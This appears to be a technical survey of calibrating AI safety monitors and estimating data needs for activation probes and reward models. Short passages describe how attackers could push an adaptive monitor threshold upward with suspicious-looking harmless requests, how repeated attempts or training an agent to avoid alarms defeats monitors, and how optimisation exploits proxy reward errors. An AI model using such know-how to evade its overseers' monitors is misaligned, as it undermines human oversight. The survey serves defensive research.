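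n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

If a monitor makes no errors on the calibration set, it takes 299 episodes to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. For an error rate below ε, the number of episodes needed is about 3/ε.

These numbers don't change if developers use the highest calibration score as the threshold instead of picking one in advance. Let t be the threshold whose actual false alarm rate is 1%. The highest score gives a false alarm rate above 1% only if it is below t, which requires all 299 scores to be below t. The probability of that is 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

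A threshold set at the highest harmless score can depend on a single strange episode. Allowing a few false alarms in the calibration set lowers the threshold, so the monitor catches more harm, but this requires more labelled episodes. The table gives the minimum number of episodes for a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

| False alarms in the calibration set | Episodes, average guarantee | Episodes, 95% confidence |
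|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 | 199 | 473 |
| 2 | 299 | 628 |
| 3 | 399 | 773 |

The last column comes from an upper confidence bound, a limit that the true rate exceeds with probability at most δ. Developers calculate this limit for each threshold and choose the lowest threshold whose limit is at or below the target. The number of episodes required depends heavily on the bound. The table uses exact binomial probabilities, while Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for the low variance of rare errors, would require 14,979 episodes with no false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues used the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which works for any loss between 0 and 1 and, in its usual form, also needs only 299 episodes when there are no errors.

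### Learn-then-Test

Some monitors have several thresholds, such as one for each step, and the combinations of thresholds have no single order from cautious to permissive. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats calibration for these monitors as a series of hypothesis tests. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) sets out the steps. For each combination, developers start by assuming that its error rate is at or above the target. They then calculate a p-value, which is an upper limit on the probability of getting a calibration result this good if the assumption is true. They keep only the combinations whose p-values are small enough to reject the assumption.

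By the union bound, developers can safely test many combinations if they divide δ equally among the tests. For a target of 1% at 95% confidence, a combination without errors then needs 757 episodes if developers test 100 combinations and 986 if they test 1,000.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the need for these extra episodes. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) applies it to lists of recommendations, starting with short lists that are almost certain to meet the target and lengthening them until a test fails. For a monitor, developers would order the settings before looking at the calibration data, test each one at the full δ and stop at the first failure. A bad setting can be accepted only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the probability of that is at most δ. The minimum therefore stays at 299 episodes, however long the sequence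 is. However, one early failure ends the search, so a poor order can leave good settings untested.

### Misses have to be calibrated on harmful episodes

Harmless episodes are easy to find. In the running example, where one episode in 1,000 is harmful, 300 random episodes contain about 299 harmless ones. Developers can even limit the false-alarm rate without labels, because a monitor that flags at most 1% of all episodes flags at most 1.001% of the harmless ones. But if the unlabelled sample includes harmful episodes with high scores, they can push the threshold up and make the monitor miss more harmful episodes.

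To limit misses, developers need the highest threshold that still catches enough harmful episodes, and only harmful episodes count towards n. In this example, it takes about 299,000 random episodes to get 299 harmful ones on average, or about 330,000 for a 95% chance of getting at least that many. A log of 10,000 episodes with 10 harmful ones is too small to support an average miss rate below 1/11, or 9.1%. At 95% confidence, the lowest limit it can support is 26%, and only if the monitor catches all ten.

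Developers can avoid most of this work by producing harmful episodes deliberately, for example by paying people to attack the system. The extra harmful episodes don't distort the miss rate, because it doesn't depend on how common harm is. But the guarantee then covers only new episodes produced in the same way, and real attacks may be different. Suppose the miss rate is guaranteed to be at most 1% on episodes like the collected ones, but only 80% of real harmful episodes are like them and the monitor misses all the rest. The real miss rate could then be as high as 20.8%.

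The collected episodes also have to be independent. Twenty jailbroken versions of each of 15 harmful prompts make 300 episodes, but they may provide little more information than 15 independent episodes. If the monitor catches every episode, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 18% with 15 independent episodes, or below 1% with 300.

### Tests on language models

Schirmer and colleagues tried both kinds of guarantee on four sets of outputs. Two contained solutions to mathematics problems by Claude and Mistral, and OpenAI's o3-mini checked the final answers. The third contained conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a model. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, scored each conversation after every turn. The fourth, FineHarm, consists of single exchanges, and a small model trained on the same dataset scored them token by token.

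The researchers compared the single threshold with two versions of E-valuator, which uses sequential hypothesis testing. After each step, E-valuator estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in an unsuccessful run than in a successful one, and it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches a set limit. If developers knew the exact ratio, a limit of 1/ε would keep the false alarm rate at or below ε for runs of any length. In practice, they estimate the ratio by training a separate classifier for each step. The second version sets the limit using extra successful runs held out from training.

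False alarms stayed within the target in nearly every test. Only the first version of E-valuator exceeded its targets, at 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, perhaps because its estimated ratios were inaccurate. It also caught the most wrong solutions at strict targets, but this is a weak advantage because it exceeded those targets. The confidence-bound threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the second version of E-valuator, and the average-guarantee threshold caught more than the confidence-bound one.

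When the simple thresholds caught a wrong solution, they did so about halfway through, while E-valuator took much longer. They were also faster on the two harmfulness datasets, although the second version of E-valuator caught the most harm in the multi-turn conversations. Speed matters for a monitor that can stop an agent before it finishes, so these results are a good reason to try a single threshold first.

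The quality of the scores mattered more than the rule. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful FineHarm outputs, but less than 80% of the harmful conversations when they used Llama Guard's scores. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the Qwen verifier's scores with Mistral's probabilities for its own words, which took no extra computation. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, this reduced the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90% to about 50%.

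Schirmer and colleagues don't report the sizes of their calibration sets, so we can't tell from their experiments how many episodes each rule needs in practice. The targets they name run from 5% to 50%. A target of 5% needs at least 19 good episodes for the average guarantee and 59 for 95% confidence. Mistral solved 26% of its problems, so collecting 59 correct solutions would take about 227 problems. The results provide little evidence about targets of 1% or 0.1%, which need far larger calibration sets.

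In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested a target of 1% on email filtering. They took suspicion scores from BERT, a small language model they trained for the task, and from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they only prompted. They set one group of thresholds using a validation set that included 1,705 legitimate emails, and another using the conformal rule and a separate set of 2,000 legitimate emails. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails.

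| Scorer | False alarms, validation threshold | False alarms, conformal | Unwanted emails caught, validation threshold | Unwanted emails caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds met the target for all three scorers, but GPT-4o then missed almost half the unwanted emails. GPT-4o gave only 10 different scores and Claude gave 11, so many emails shared a score, and moving the threshold past that score changed the verdict on all of them. GPT-4o's false alarm rate jumped from 0.1% at one threshold to 1.5% at the next. Running GPT-4o three times with some randomness and averaging the scores gave 105 different values. With these averages, the conformal threshold caught 73% of unwanted emails at a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

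Chance can't explain an error as large as the 4.0%, which Bista and colleagues present as a danger of thresholds that have no guarantee. A threshold with a true rate of 4% would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, and the probability that it flags 17 or fewer is far below one in a million. The cause is more likely to be how the validation method treated tied scores, or a difference between the validation and test emails. If it was ties, choosing the threshold more carefully on the same validation emails might have worked about as well as the conformal rule.

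They also varied the size of the calibration set for BERT. The false alarm rate averaged 0.6% at every size, but its standard deviation across calibration sets fell from 0.6 points with 100 emails to 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. A single set of 100 emails could easily give a rate above 1%. They recommend at least 1,000 emails, which is sensible for a 1% target.

### Few false alarms can go with many misses

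A monitor that raises an alarm on a random 1% of episodes has a false alarm rate of 1%, but it also misses 99% of harmful episodes. The miss rate can't be measured from harmless episodes, however many there are, because it depends on how the monitor scores harmful ones.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built detectors that learn only from safe data, using about 206,000 examples for each of six language models. The detectors look for activations that are unusual for safe inputs. At thresholds where 5% of safe inputs set off an alarm, their two main methods caught between 26% and 72% of unsafe inputs, depending on the method and the model. A probe also trained on unsafe examples caught 88% to 96% at the same false alarm rate. Deep SVDD, an older method that also learns only from safe data, caught fewer than 5% on three of the six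 models, which is worse than raising alarms at random. A developer with only safe data could set all these detectors to a 5% false alarm rate but couldn't tell which ones worked.

Developers who want to limit both false alarms and missed failures need calibration episodes with and without failures, and sometimes no threshold is good enough. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with a probe that uses a model's activations to predict when a robot is about to fail. The model controls the robot from camera images and written instructions. They used Learn-then-Test to look for thresholds that kept the false alarm rate on successful runs below a set maximum and also set off an alarm in time for a minimum share of failures. Each target had its own test, and a threshold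 passed only if both tests rejected the hypothesis that it missed the target, so its overall p-value was the larger of the two.

Their 14 calibration sets had 158 to 209 episodes each, of which 66 to 90 were successes. These are small numbers for the tests they ran. They set overall confidence at 90% but started the sequence of tests from 40 different places, so the 10% allowance for error was split 40 ways and each sequence had to meet a significance level of 0.25%. At that level, meeting a false alarm target of 10% takes at least 57 successes with no false alarms, and even 90 successes allow only one false alarm. No target for timely detection passed together with the 10% false alarm target in at least half the sets. A false alarm target of 1% would have needed at least 597 successes.

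With a false alarm target of 20%, seven of the 14 sets supported a guarantee of catching at least 35% of failures in time. On new episodes of the same tasks, their thresholds averaged a false alarm rate of 10.4% and caught 58.1% of failures in time. The other seven sets gave no threshold, and across false alarm targets of 15% to 50%, between four and seven sets gave none. It is useful to learn before deployment that a set gives no threshold, but this doesn't show whether the scorer is poor or the calibration set is too small.

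Podolinsky and colleagues contrast this with a conformal threshold, which could be computed for every calibration set but met its false alarm target on the same tasks in only 57% to 71% of cases. They say such methods can give "a false sense of safety". This is roughly what theory predicts, though, because a guarantee that holds on average lets the true rate exceed the target for nearly half of all calibration sets. Developers who need the target to hold for their own monitor should use the high-probability version.

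More than half the robot episodes were failures, so a false alarm rate of at most 20% and a detection rate of at least 35% guaranteed that at least 71% of alarms were real. If one episode in 1,000 were harmful, the same rates would guarantee only that about one alarm in 570 was real.

### Updating the threshold during deployment

Conformal decision theory offers a way to control errors without a calibration set. The monitor starts with any threshold and adjusts it after each episode. To keep false alarms at a share ε of all episodes, the update is

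τ_(t+1) = τ_t + η(F_t − ε),

where τ_t is the threshold for episode t, F_t is 1 if that episode set off a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495 and every other episode lowers it by 0.0005, so 99 episodes without a false alarm cancel out one with.

Over T episodes, the threshold's total change is η times the difference between the number of false alarms and εT. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a threshold above 1 produces no alarms and starts to fall, so it can never exceed 1 + η. The share of episodes with false alarms is therefore at most

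ε + (1 + η)/(ηT).

After 10,000 episodes in this example, the limit is 1.21%. The proof doesn't assume that episodes are independent or come from the same source, so the limit holds even if the traffic changes completely. It applies only to the average over the whole period, and a monitor with random scores would meet it too.

Getting feedback on false alarms takes fairly little extra work. An episode without an alarm can't be a false alarm, so reviewers only have to label the episodes that raised one, and they probably investigate those anyway.

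The corresponding rule for misses updates the threshold only after episodes that reviewers know to be harmful, whether or not they set off an alarm. T in the formula becomes the number of those episodes. With η = 0.05, getting within 5 points of the target takes 420 harmful episodes, or about 420,000 random ones in the running example. Reviewers could check a random tenth of the episodes without alarms and count each miss ten times. This keeps the average correct, but each miss moves the threshold ten times as far.

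Attackers could also exploit the updates by sending harmless requests that look suspicious. Each false alarm raises the threshold, and ten in a row raise it by about 0.5, which may be enough to let a real attack through. Developers can prevent this by capping the threshold, but then the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

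## Measured learning curves for monitors and reward models

A calibration set of 99 or 299 episodes is enough only for a scorer that is already fitted. For the fitting itself, bounds based on the number of a probe's possible settings require millions of examples. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives only about 40,000 for a probe with 4,096 inputs, but it multiplies the number of weights by the 2^32 values each can take, instead of raising 2^32 to the power of the number of weights. With the correct count, its formula gives about 73 million.

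Researchers get more useful numbers by measuring a learning curve. They draw a small training set at random, fit the monitor or reward model, and test it on a fixed group of separate episodes. They repeat this with other random draws of the same size, average the results, and move on to larger training sets. The averages form the curve, and the spread between draws of the same size shows how much the result depends on which examples were drawn.

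### Two ways to summarise a curve

Checkervarty defines a curve's saturation point as the smallest training size after which no further doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 to the AUROC. This definition is easy to understand but imprecise, because with eight draws at each size, the measured gain from one size to the next has a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01. Chance can therefore easily move the saturation point to a neighbouring size.

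The half-gain size comes from fitting a smooth curve to all the measurements:

A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−k)).

Here A(n) is the AUROC after training on n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and k is its steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples needed to achieve half of the possible gain, U − L. A developer would want many more examples than this. If k is 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes 9m examples, which is about 200 when m is 22 and about 1,500 when m is 164.

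A monitor can also keep improving after its AUROC has saturated. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless episodes follow bell curves of equal width. At a false alarm rate of 1%, raising the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 then raises the share of harmful episodes caught from 72% to 83%. If doubling the data produced this gain, the curve would count as saturated under the 0.01 rule, but many developers would still pay for the extra data.

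### Three concepts and fourteen test sets

Checkervarty's study, a single-author preprint from October 2026, covers probes for three concepts: whether much depends on the outcome of a situation ("high-stakes"), whether a reply could injure someone who followed it ("harmful"), and whether a reply did what the user asked ("instruction"). The fourteen evaluation sets contain 6,462 conversations, half of them positive examples. Most of the harmful and instruction sets pair a good and a bad reply to the same request, so a probe can't succeed on these by recognising the topic.

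Four language models wrote the training conversations from either a general prompt, which gave a definition and one example, or a detailed prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, mainly using activations from Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open-weight model. The table gives AUROC with the detailed prompts, averaged over the four models. The half-gain sizes are medians over fitted curves for individual evaluation sets.

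| Concept | 10 | 30 | 80 | 170 | 350 | 590 | Saturation point | Half-gain size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 110–170 | 22 |
| Harmful | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 110–350 | 22 |
| Instruction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 350 to over 590 | 164 |

Cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 lowered the AUROC of high-stakes probes by at most 0.024 and of harmful probes by at most 0.055. Instruction probes lost between 0.076 and 0.208, depending on which model wrote the data, and two of their four learning curves were still rising at 590 conversations.

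A monitor's learning curve can level off below the score the monitor could reach with better training data. On ToolACE, a set of tool-using conversations and the closest of the fourteen sets to an agent's log, the high-stakes probes averaged 0.80 after training on 80 synthetic conversations and only 0.82 after 590. Probes of the same design reached about 0.98 on each concept when they trained on conversations from the evaluation sets. The activations therefore contain the information the probes need, and the low plateau comes from the synthetic conversations.

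More training data can make a probe worse. With the general prompt, the AUROC of instruction probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B's conversations fell from 0.78 at 80 conversations to 0.71 at 590. The prompt didn't mention the failures in the evaluation sets, so the extra conversations may have trained the probes further on other failures.

The probes reached 0.97 when trained on 300 labelled real conversations from the same sources as the instruction tests, compared with 0.84 when trained on 590 synthetic ones. A developer who can label a few hundred episodes from the system's actual traffic should probably do that before generating thousands of synthetic ones. However, this advantage depends on a close match between training and test sources, and a developer of a new system may have no traffic to label.

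When Checkervarty asked a language model to write new prompts based on samples from one evaluation set, the plateau rose by up to 0.23, while the half-gain size changed by a factor of less than 1.2. Repeatedly attacking the probes and adding the results to the training data raised the AUROC of instruction probes by 0.12 and high-stakes probes by 0.05, but barely affected harmful probes. No attack-trained probe beat the best probe trained on ordinary synthetic data for the same concept. Developers therefore have to judge a data source by both how fast a probe learns from it and how well the probe can eventually perform.

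The counts in the table leave out the 290 to 1,908 real labelled conversations, depending on the concept, that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training each probe. A team with only 80 labelled conversations couldn't do this. It could use a second synthetic set to decide when to stop, as Checkervarty did in the tests with real training data, but the main curves don't show how well that would work with synthetic training data.

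The order of the concepts stayed broadly the same on three smaller language models, but the number of conversations needed changed. Harmful probes saturated at 170 conversations on Mistral-NeMo-12B and were still improving at 590 on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, so the range of 110 to 350 conversations is a weak basis for planning a harmful probe on another model. Instruction probes on Llama-3.2-1B never learned the concept.

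Across 383 fitted curves, the evaluation set and its concept explained 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale). The probed model, the model that wrote the data and the prompt together explained less than 10%. Estimates for individual curves are much less certain, and on about a third of the curves the 95% interval covered more than a factor of ten.

### What one kind of conversation teaches about another

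Instruction probes might need more data because their tests contain six kinds of conversation, while the tests for each other concept contain four. To check this, Checkervarty sorted the training conversations by the evaluation set they matched, then compared probes trained on each kind alone, on a mixture of all kinds, and on the mixture without that kind.

| Concept | Training data | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | Gain kept without own kind | AUROC on other kinds |
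|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Synthetic | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 |
| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harmful | Synthetic | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Harmful | Real | 9 | 20 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Instruction | Synthetic | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Instruction | Real | 17 | 75 | 51% | 0.59 |

The figures are medians. For the last column, Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the other kinds from the same data source.

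Whatever the concept, a probe needs only about 7 to 11 synthetic conversations of each kind to achieve half its gain on that kind. The concepts differ in how much training on one kind helps with the others. A probe that learns to recognise high stakes in medical notes can also recognise them in ordinary chats. But a probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusals was close to chance on every other kind of instruction failure, such as contradicting a supplied document, so a probe learns little about any particular failure from most conversations in a mixed instruction set. On a logarithmic scale, Checkervarty attributes to this effect 79% of the difference in half-gain size between instruction and the other concepts with synthetic data, and 66% with real data.

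Developers can use the last column to estimate how much data a mixture needs. If a concept has K kinds and a probe trained on one has an AUROC of T on the others, the estimated multiplier is

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

The multiplier is 1 when T is 1, because any kind can then replace any other. When T is 0.5, the other kinds are useless, so the multiplier is K, the number of kinds. With five kinds and a T of 0.7, the multiplier is 3.4, so if one kind has a half-gain size of 12, the mixture's is about 41. This rule came within a factor of two of the measured multiplier for 12 of the 14 evaluation sets on real data and 8 of 13 on synthetic data.

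That is accurate enough to choose between budgets of 100 and 1,000 conversations, but not to plan for a particular kind. Among instruction failures, T didn't show which kinds needed more data. Checkervarty also tried 118 other measurements of the evaluation sets, including the spread of their activations, but none predicted the half-gain size better than knowing the concept did.

The rule also requires a complete list of the kinds of instruction failure. If developers leave one out, the figures for the mixtures suggest that they will lose a third to a half of the possible gain on it. For the kinds on the list, the median half-gain size with their own synthetic data ranges from 5 to 44.

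### Other curves for probes

Checkervarty reports that the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues (2025) also levelled off, at an amount of data that depended on the probe's design and the mix of synthetic and target-source conversations. McKenzie and colleagues studied how few target-source conversations developers need to add to a synthetic set. Checkervarty reused their four evaluation sets but tested only one probe design, so the 110–170 range shouldn't replace their results for other designs.

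Kirch and colleagues (2026) compared ways of generating training data in *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation*. According to Checkervarty, they found that the choice of method mattered most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a reply, and less for those visible in its wording. This is consistent with the instruction results, because a polite and fluent reply may still have ignored the request. Kirch and colleagues concluded that good performance in a new domain may require much more varied training data.

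Liu and colleagues (2024) found that truthfulness probes did as well with 10 examples from each dataset as with 800, while adding new datasets kept helping. Such results have led researchers to advise collecting many kinds of data instead of more examples of each kind. Checkervarty's results support this advice for instruction-following, but for high-stakes probes, another kind of data helps little because the existing kinds already cover it.

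In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a learning curve outside safety, for probes that predict whether a language model needs a tool, such as a calculator, to solve a task. They labelled each task by checking whether the model could solve it without one. Across six models, the probes had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.89 when trained on 90 tasks, and between 0.89 and 0.96 when trained on 900. The largest probe had 663,552 inputs, more than 700 per training example, which is further evidence that the number of weights in a probe is a poor guide to how much data it needs.

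Sun and colleagues observe that the benefit of more data shrinks beyond 450 examples. By Checkervarty's stricter definition of saturation, however, five of the six curves had not saturated between 675 and 900 examples. The test tasks came from the same 15 task types as the training tasks, so the curves measure how quickly a probe learns familiar types. Whether a few hundred examples are enough for a probe depends on how similar the test data is to the training data and on the smallest improvement that developers care about.

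### Testing reward models against a gold standard

A realistic test of a reward model has to include what happens when developers train or select for high scores. This requires true rewards for a very large number of answers, which would be expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

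They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of the optimisation by the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score under best-of-n follows

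d(α − βd).

The gold score rises at first, peaks when d is α/(2β), and then falls as selection increasingly favours answers that the proxy overrates. One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer with the highest proxy score was "a sponge" when there were 10 to choose from, and a confused sentence about a tornado when there were 100. The tornado answer's proxy score was almost four times as high, but its gold score was negative. Results for single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts followed the formula well.

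α and β changed smoothly as the proxy grew, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size. More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but they found no equally clean pattern in α and β as the amount of data changed. The study therefore gives no formula for how much data to collect.

The rough minimum was 2,000 comparisons, below which proxy reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A model that gives every answer a 50% chance of winning has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. For a well-calibrated model that is equally confident about every pair, these losses correspond to choosing the better answer about 56% and 64% of the time, respectively. Larger proxies improved faster beyond the minimum but didn't need substantially less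 data to reach it.

The extra comparisons had to be new to help. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons took as many steps as training once on 8,000, but it lowered the loss only to 0.684 and didn't improve the gold score. Short training was therefore not the only reason the smaller datasets did badly.

### The square-root-log law

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a formula for the effect of data size. In their formula, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

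√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the original policy that developers allow.

The formula comes from a selection problem. Suppose the true rewards of a model's possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Someone who could see the true rewards could pick an answer 1.54σ above average from 10 random answers, 2.51σ above from 100 and 3.24σ above from 1,000. For large N, the best of N is about σ√(2 ln N) above average. Each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before, because very good answers are increasingly rare. Choosing the best of N requires a divergence of about ln N, so limiting the divergence to K limits the gain to σ√(2K).

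The comparisons set another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this selection problem, they give no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than to choose the best of the compared answers that suit the new prompt. If each answer suits a random prompt with probability p, then on average at most 2pM of them do. Aouad and colleagues prove that, however developers use the comparisons, the gain is at most

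σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers once is enough for a policy to come close to this limit. This takes at most M comparisons and gives the full ranking, so the policy can choose the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so for large M and K the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The result has the same form with noisy labels, because each answer takes part in many comparisons and its share of wins becomes reliable even if many individual labels are wrong. When there are few comparisons, though, the noise lowers the guaranteed gain.

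Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, mostly about everyday chatbot tasks and coding, and made 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, selected the best of N by proxy score and recorded the highest average gold score over all values of N.

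With the smallest proxy and clean labels, a straight-line function of √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results were similar with larger proxies, with noisy labels, and with an idealised form of reinforcement learning in place of best-of-N. This is strong evidence that returns diminish sharply. The evidence for the square root is weaker, since ln M alone explained 99.0% and fit slightly better with noisy labels on the smallest proxy. With larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better by a small but statistically significant margin. The two functions have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so distinguishing them would require much larger datasets.

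The experiment also differs from the selection problem. No comparison covered any of the answers to the test prompts, so the proxies had to generalise to them, which the derivation assumes is impossible. The gold scores of individual prompts were skewed instead of following a bell curve. The formula may still describe reward-model training well, but its success in these tests doesn't confirm the explanation behind it.

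Part of the measured improvement may also come from longer training. Each proxy saw its comparisons once, with 600 comparisons per update, so the proxy with 600 comparisons had one update and the one with 300,000 had 500. Aouad and colleagues describe no test like Gao and colleagues' repeated training, so the low scores at the start of the curve could partly reflect too few updates.

### What ten times more comparisons buys

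Suppose a developer has 30,000 comparisons, and 1% of the compared answers would suit a typical new prompt (p = 0.01). The upper limit on the gain is then σ√(2 ln 601), or 3.58σ. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the limit by 17%, to σ√(2 ln 6,001), or 4.17σ.

To get this increase, the developer must also optimise harder. Reaching the first limit takes a divergence budget of at least 6.4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,600 answers. Reaching the second takes a budget of at least 8.7, or the best of about 16,000. Under the formula, the extra 270,000 comparisons bring no benefit if the budget stays at 6.4. If the developer raises the budget without collecting more data, the limit stays at 3.58σ, and Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that the true reward could fall.

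The value of p in this example is invented, but the shape of the fitted curve doesn't depend on it. If the peak score follows a straight line in √(ln M), going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons provides about a third of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000. Another tenfold increase, to three million, would add slightly less if the pattern held that far.

Aouad and colleagues selected N by looking at the gold scores of the test answers, so these peaks are what a developer could achieve with perfect knowledge of when to stop. In practice, developers must estimate the stopping point from a limited number of trusted judgements. They should therefore use some of their labelled comparisons to check the optimised policy, even if this leaves fewer for training.

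### Clean labels or more labels

With diminishing returns this steep, money could be better spent checking labels than collecting more. In Aouad and colleagues' noisy experiments, the Bradley–Terry model reversed 33.6% of the labels. If errors were equally likely on every pair, the earlier formula for noisy labels would multiply the data requirement by 1/(1 − 2 × 0.336)², or about 9.3, so 300,000 noisy comparisons would be about as useful as 32,000 clean ones. The true difference is probably smaller, because Bradley–Terry noise mostly affects pairs with similar rewards, where choosing the wrong answer loses little reward.

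By this calculation, a small, carefully checked dataset is better if checking a comparison costs less than about nine times as much as collecting a noisy one. But the dataset must still cover enough prompts. A developer who removes all the unusual prompts because judges disagreed about them may get clean labels but a reward model that fails on those prompts.

Human judges also make mistakes that don't average out. If they consistently prefer longer answers, more comparisons will strengthen the reward model's bias toward length. Gao and colleagues note that their method leaves out the difference between the labels and what people want, so it gives only a lower limit on overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues likewise used no human labels and trained no policies, and they plan to do both next. Their curves show how proxies learn to imitate another reward model, which may be easier than learning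 human preferences.

### Why reward models keep gaining

Checkervarty's best curves level off after a few hundred conversations, while Aouad and colleagues' proxies were still improving at 300,000 comparisons. Much of this difference comes from counting conversations in one case and comparisons in the other. The 300,000 comparisons cover only 1,000 prompts, and the smallest training set of 600 comparisons covers two. Counted in prompts, Aouad and colleagues' curves run from 2 to 1,000, which is close to Checkervarty's range of 10 to 590 conversations. The 300 comparisons per prompt provide information about which answers are better, but a proxy trained on two prompts has little basis for judging answers to others. Since the number of prompts and the number of comparisons rose together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

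The tasks also differ, because a probe makes one distinction, while a general reward model has to rank answers about code, mathematics and creative writing, where different qualities make an answer good. Learning to recognise good code may help little with judging stories, so in this respect a reward model is more like an instruction probe than a high-stakes one. A probe also uses activations from a language model that has already learned a lot about conversations. Aouad and colleagues fitted far more parameters, because they trained all of a proxy's weights.

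AUROC and the gain from best-of-N selection also measure different things. AUROC can't exceed 1, and it averages over random pairs, most of which are easy for a good probe. The gain from best-of-N can keep growing as N rises, and it depends on the few highest-scoring answers, so small errors in ranking them matter a great deal.

The same errors in a proxy lose more reward as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose a proxy's score is the true reward plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The proxy picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time, however many answers it has to rank. Choosing the best of 10 answers by proxy score raises the true reward by 1.09σ on average, which is 0.45σ less than choosing by the true reward itself. With 1,000 answers, the gain is 2.29σ and the shortfall is 0.95σ. More training comparisons reduce the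 errors, so they help more when the proxy selects from more answers. In this example, the true reward still rises with stronger selection. The declines that Gao and colleagues observed require more harmful errors, such as a proxy that greatly overrates a few unusual answers.

A monitor that only reads ordinary traffic doesn't face this pressure, because nobody is choosing episodes for their low suspicion scores. The pressure appears if attackers can try many versions of a request until one gets through, or if developers train an agent to avoid alarms. An attacker who tries 1,000 versions needs only one that the monitor scores too low. A probe that saturated after 110 conversations in Checkervarty's tests might then need far more data, and its AUROC on ordinary test conversations wouldn't show that.

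## Methods that get by with fewer labels

Most of the learning curves above come from examples that researchers picked at random or generated in bulk. Developers can try to use fewer labels by choosing which examples to label, using plentiful harmless episodes, generating extra harmful ones or paying for cheaper labels. The size of the saving depends on the baseline. A method may need a tenth as many labels as an older training procedure, yet do no better than a newer procedure with randomly chosen examples.

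### Asking about the most informative pairs

In active learning, the labels collected so far determine which example to label next. This saves the most labels when the task is to find a threshold. Suppose a developer has 1,000 episodes sorted by suspicion score, every harmful episode scores higher than every harmless one, and labels are never wrong. Labeling the middle episode settles the labels of half the list, and the developer can find the boundary with ten labels by repeating this on the remaining half. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2017) notes that in many problems the number of labels needed for a target error rate ε grows with ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, but that noisy labels reduce this advantage. If one label in ten is wrong, all ten labels in this search are right only 35% of the time, and an early mistake sends the search into the wrong half.

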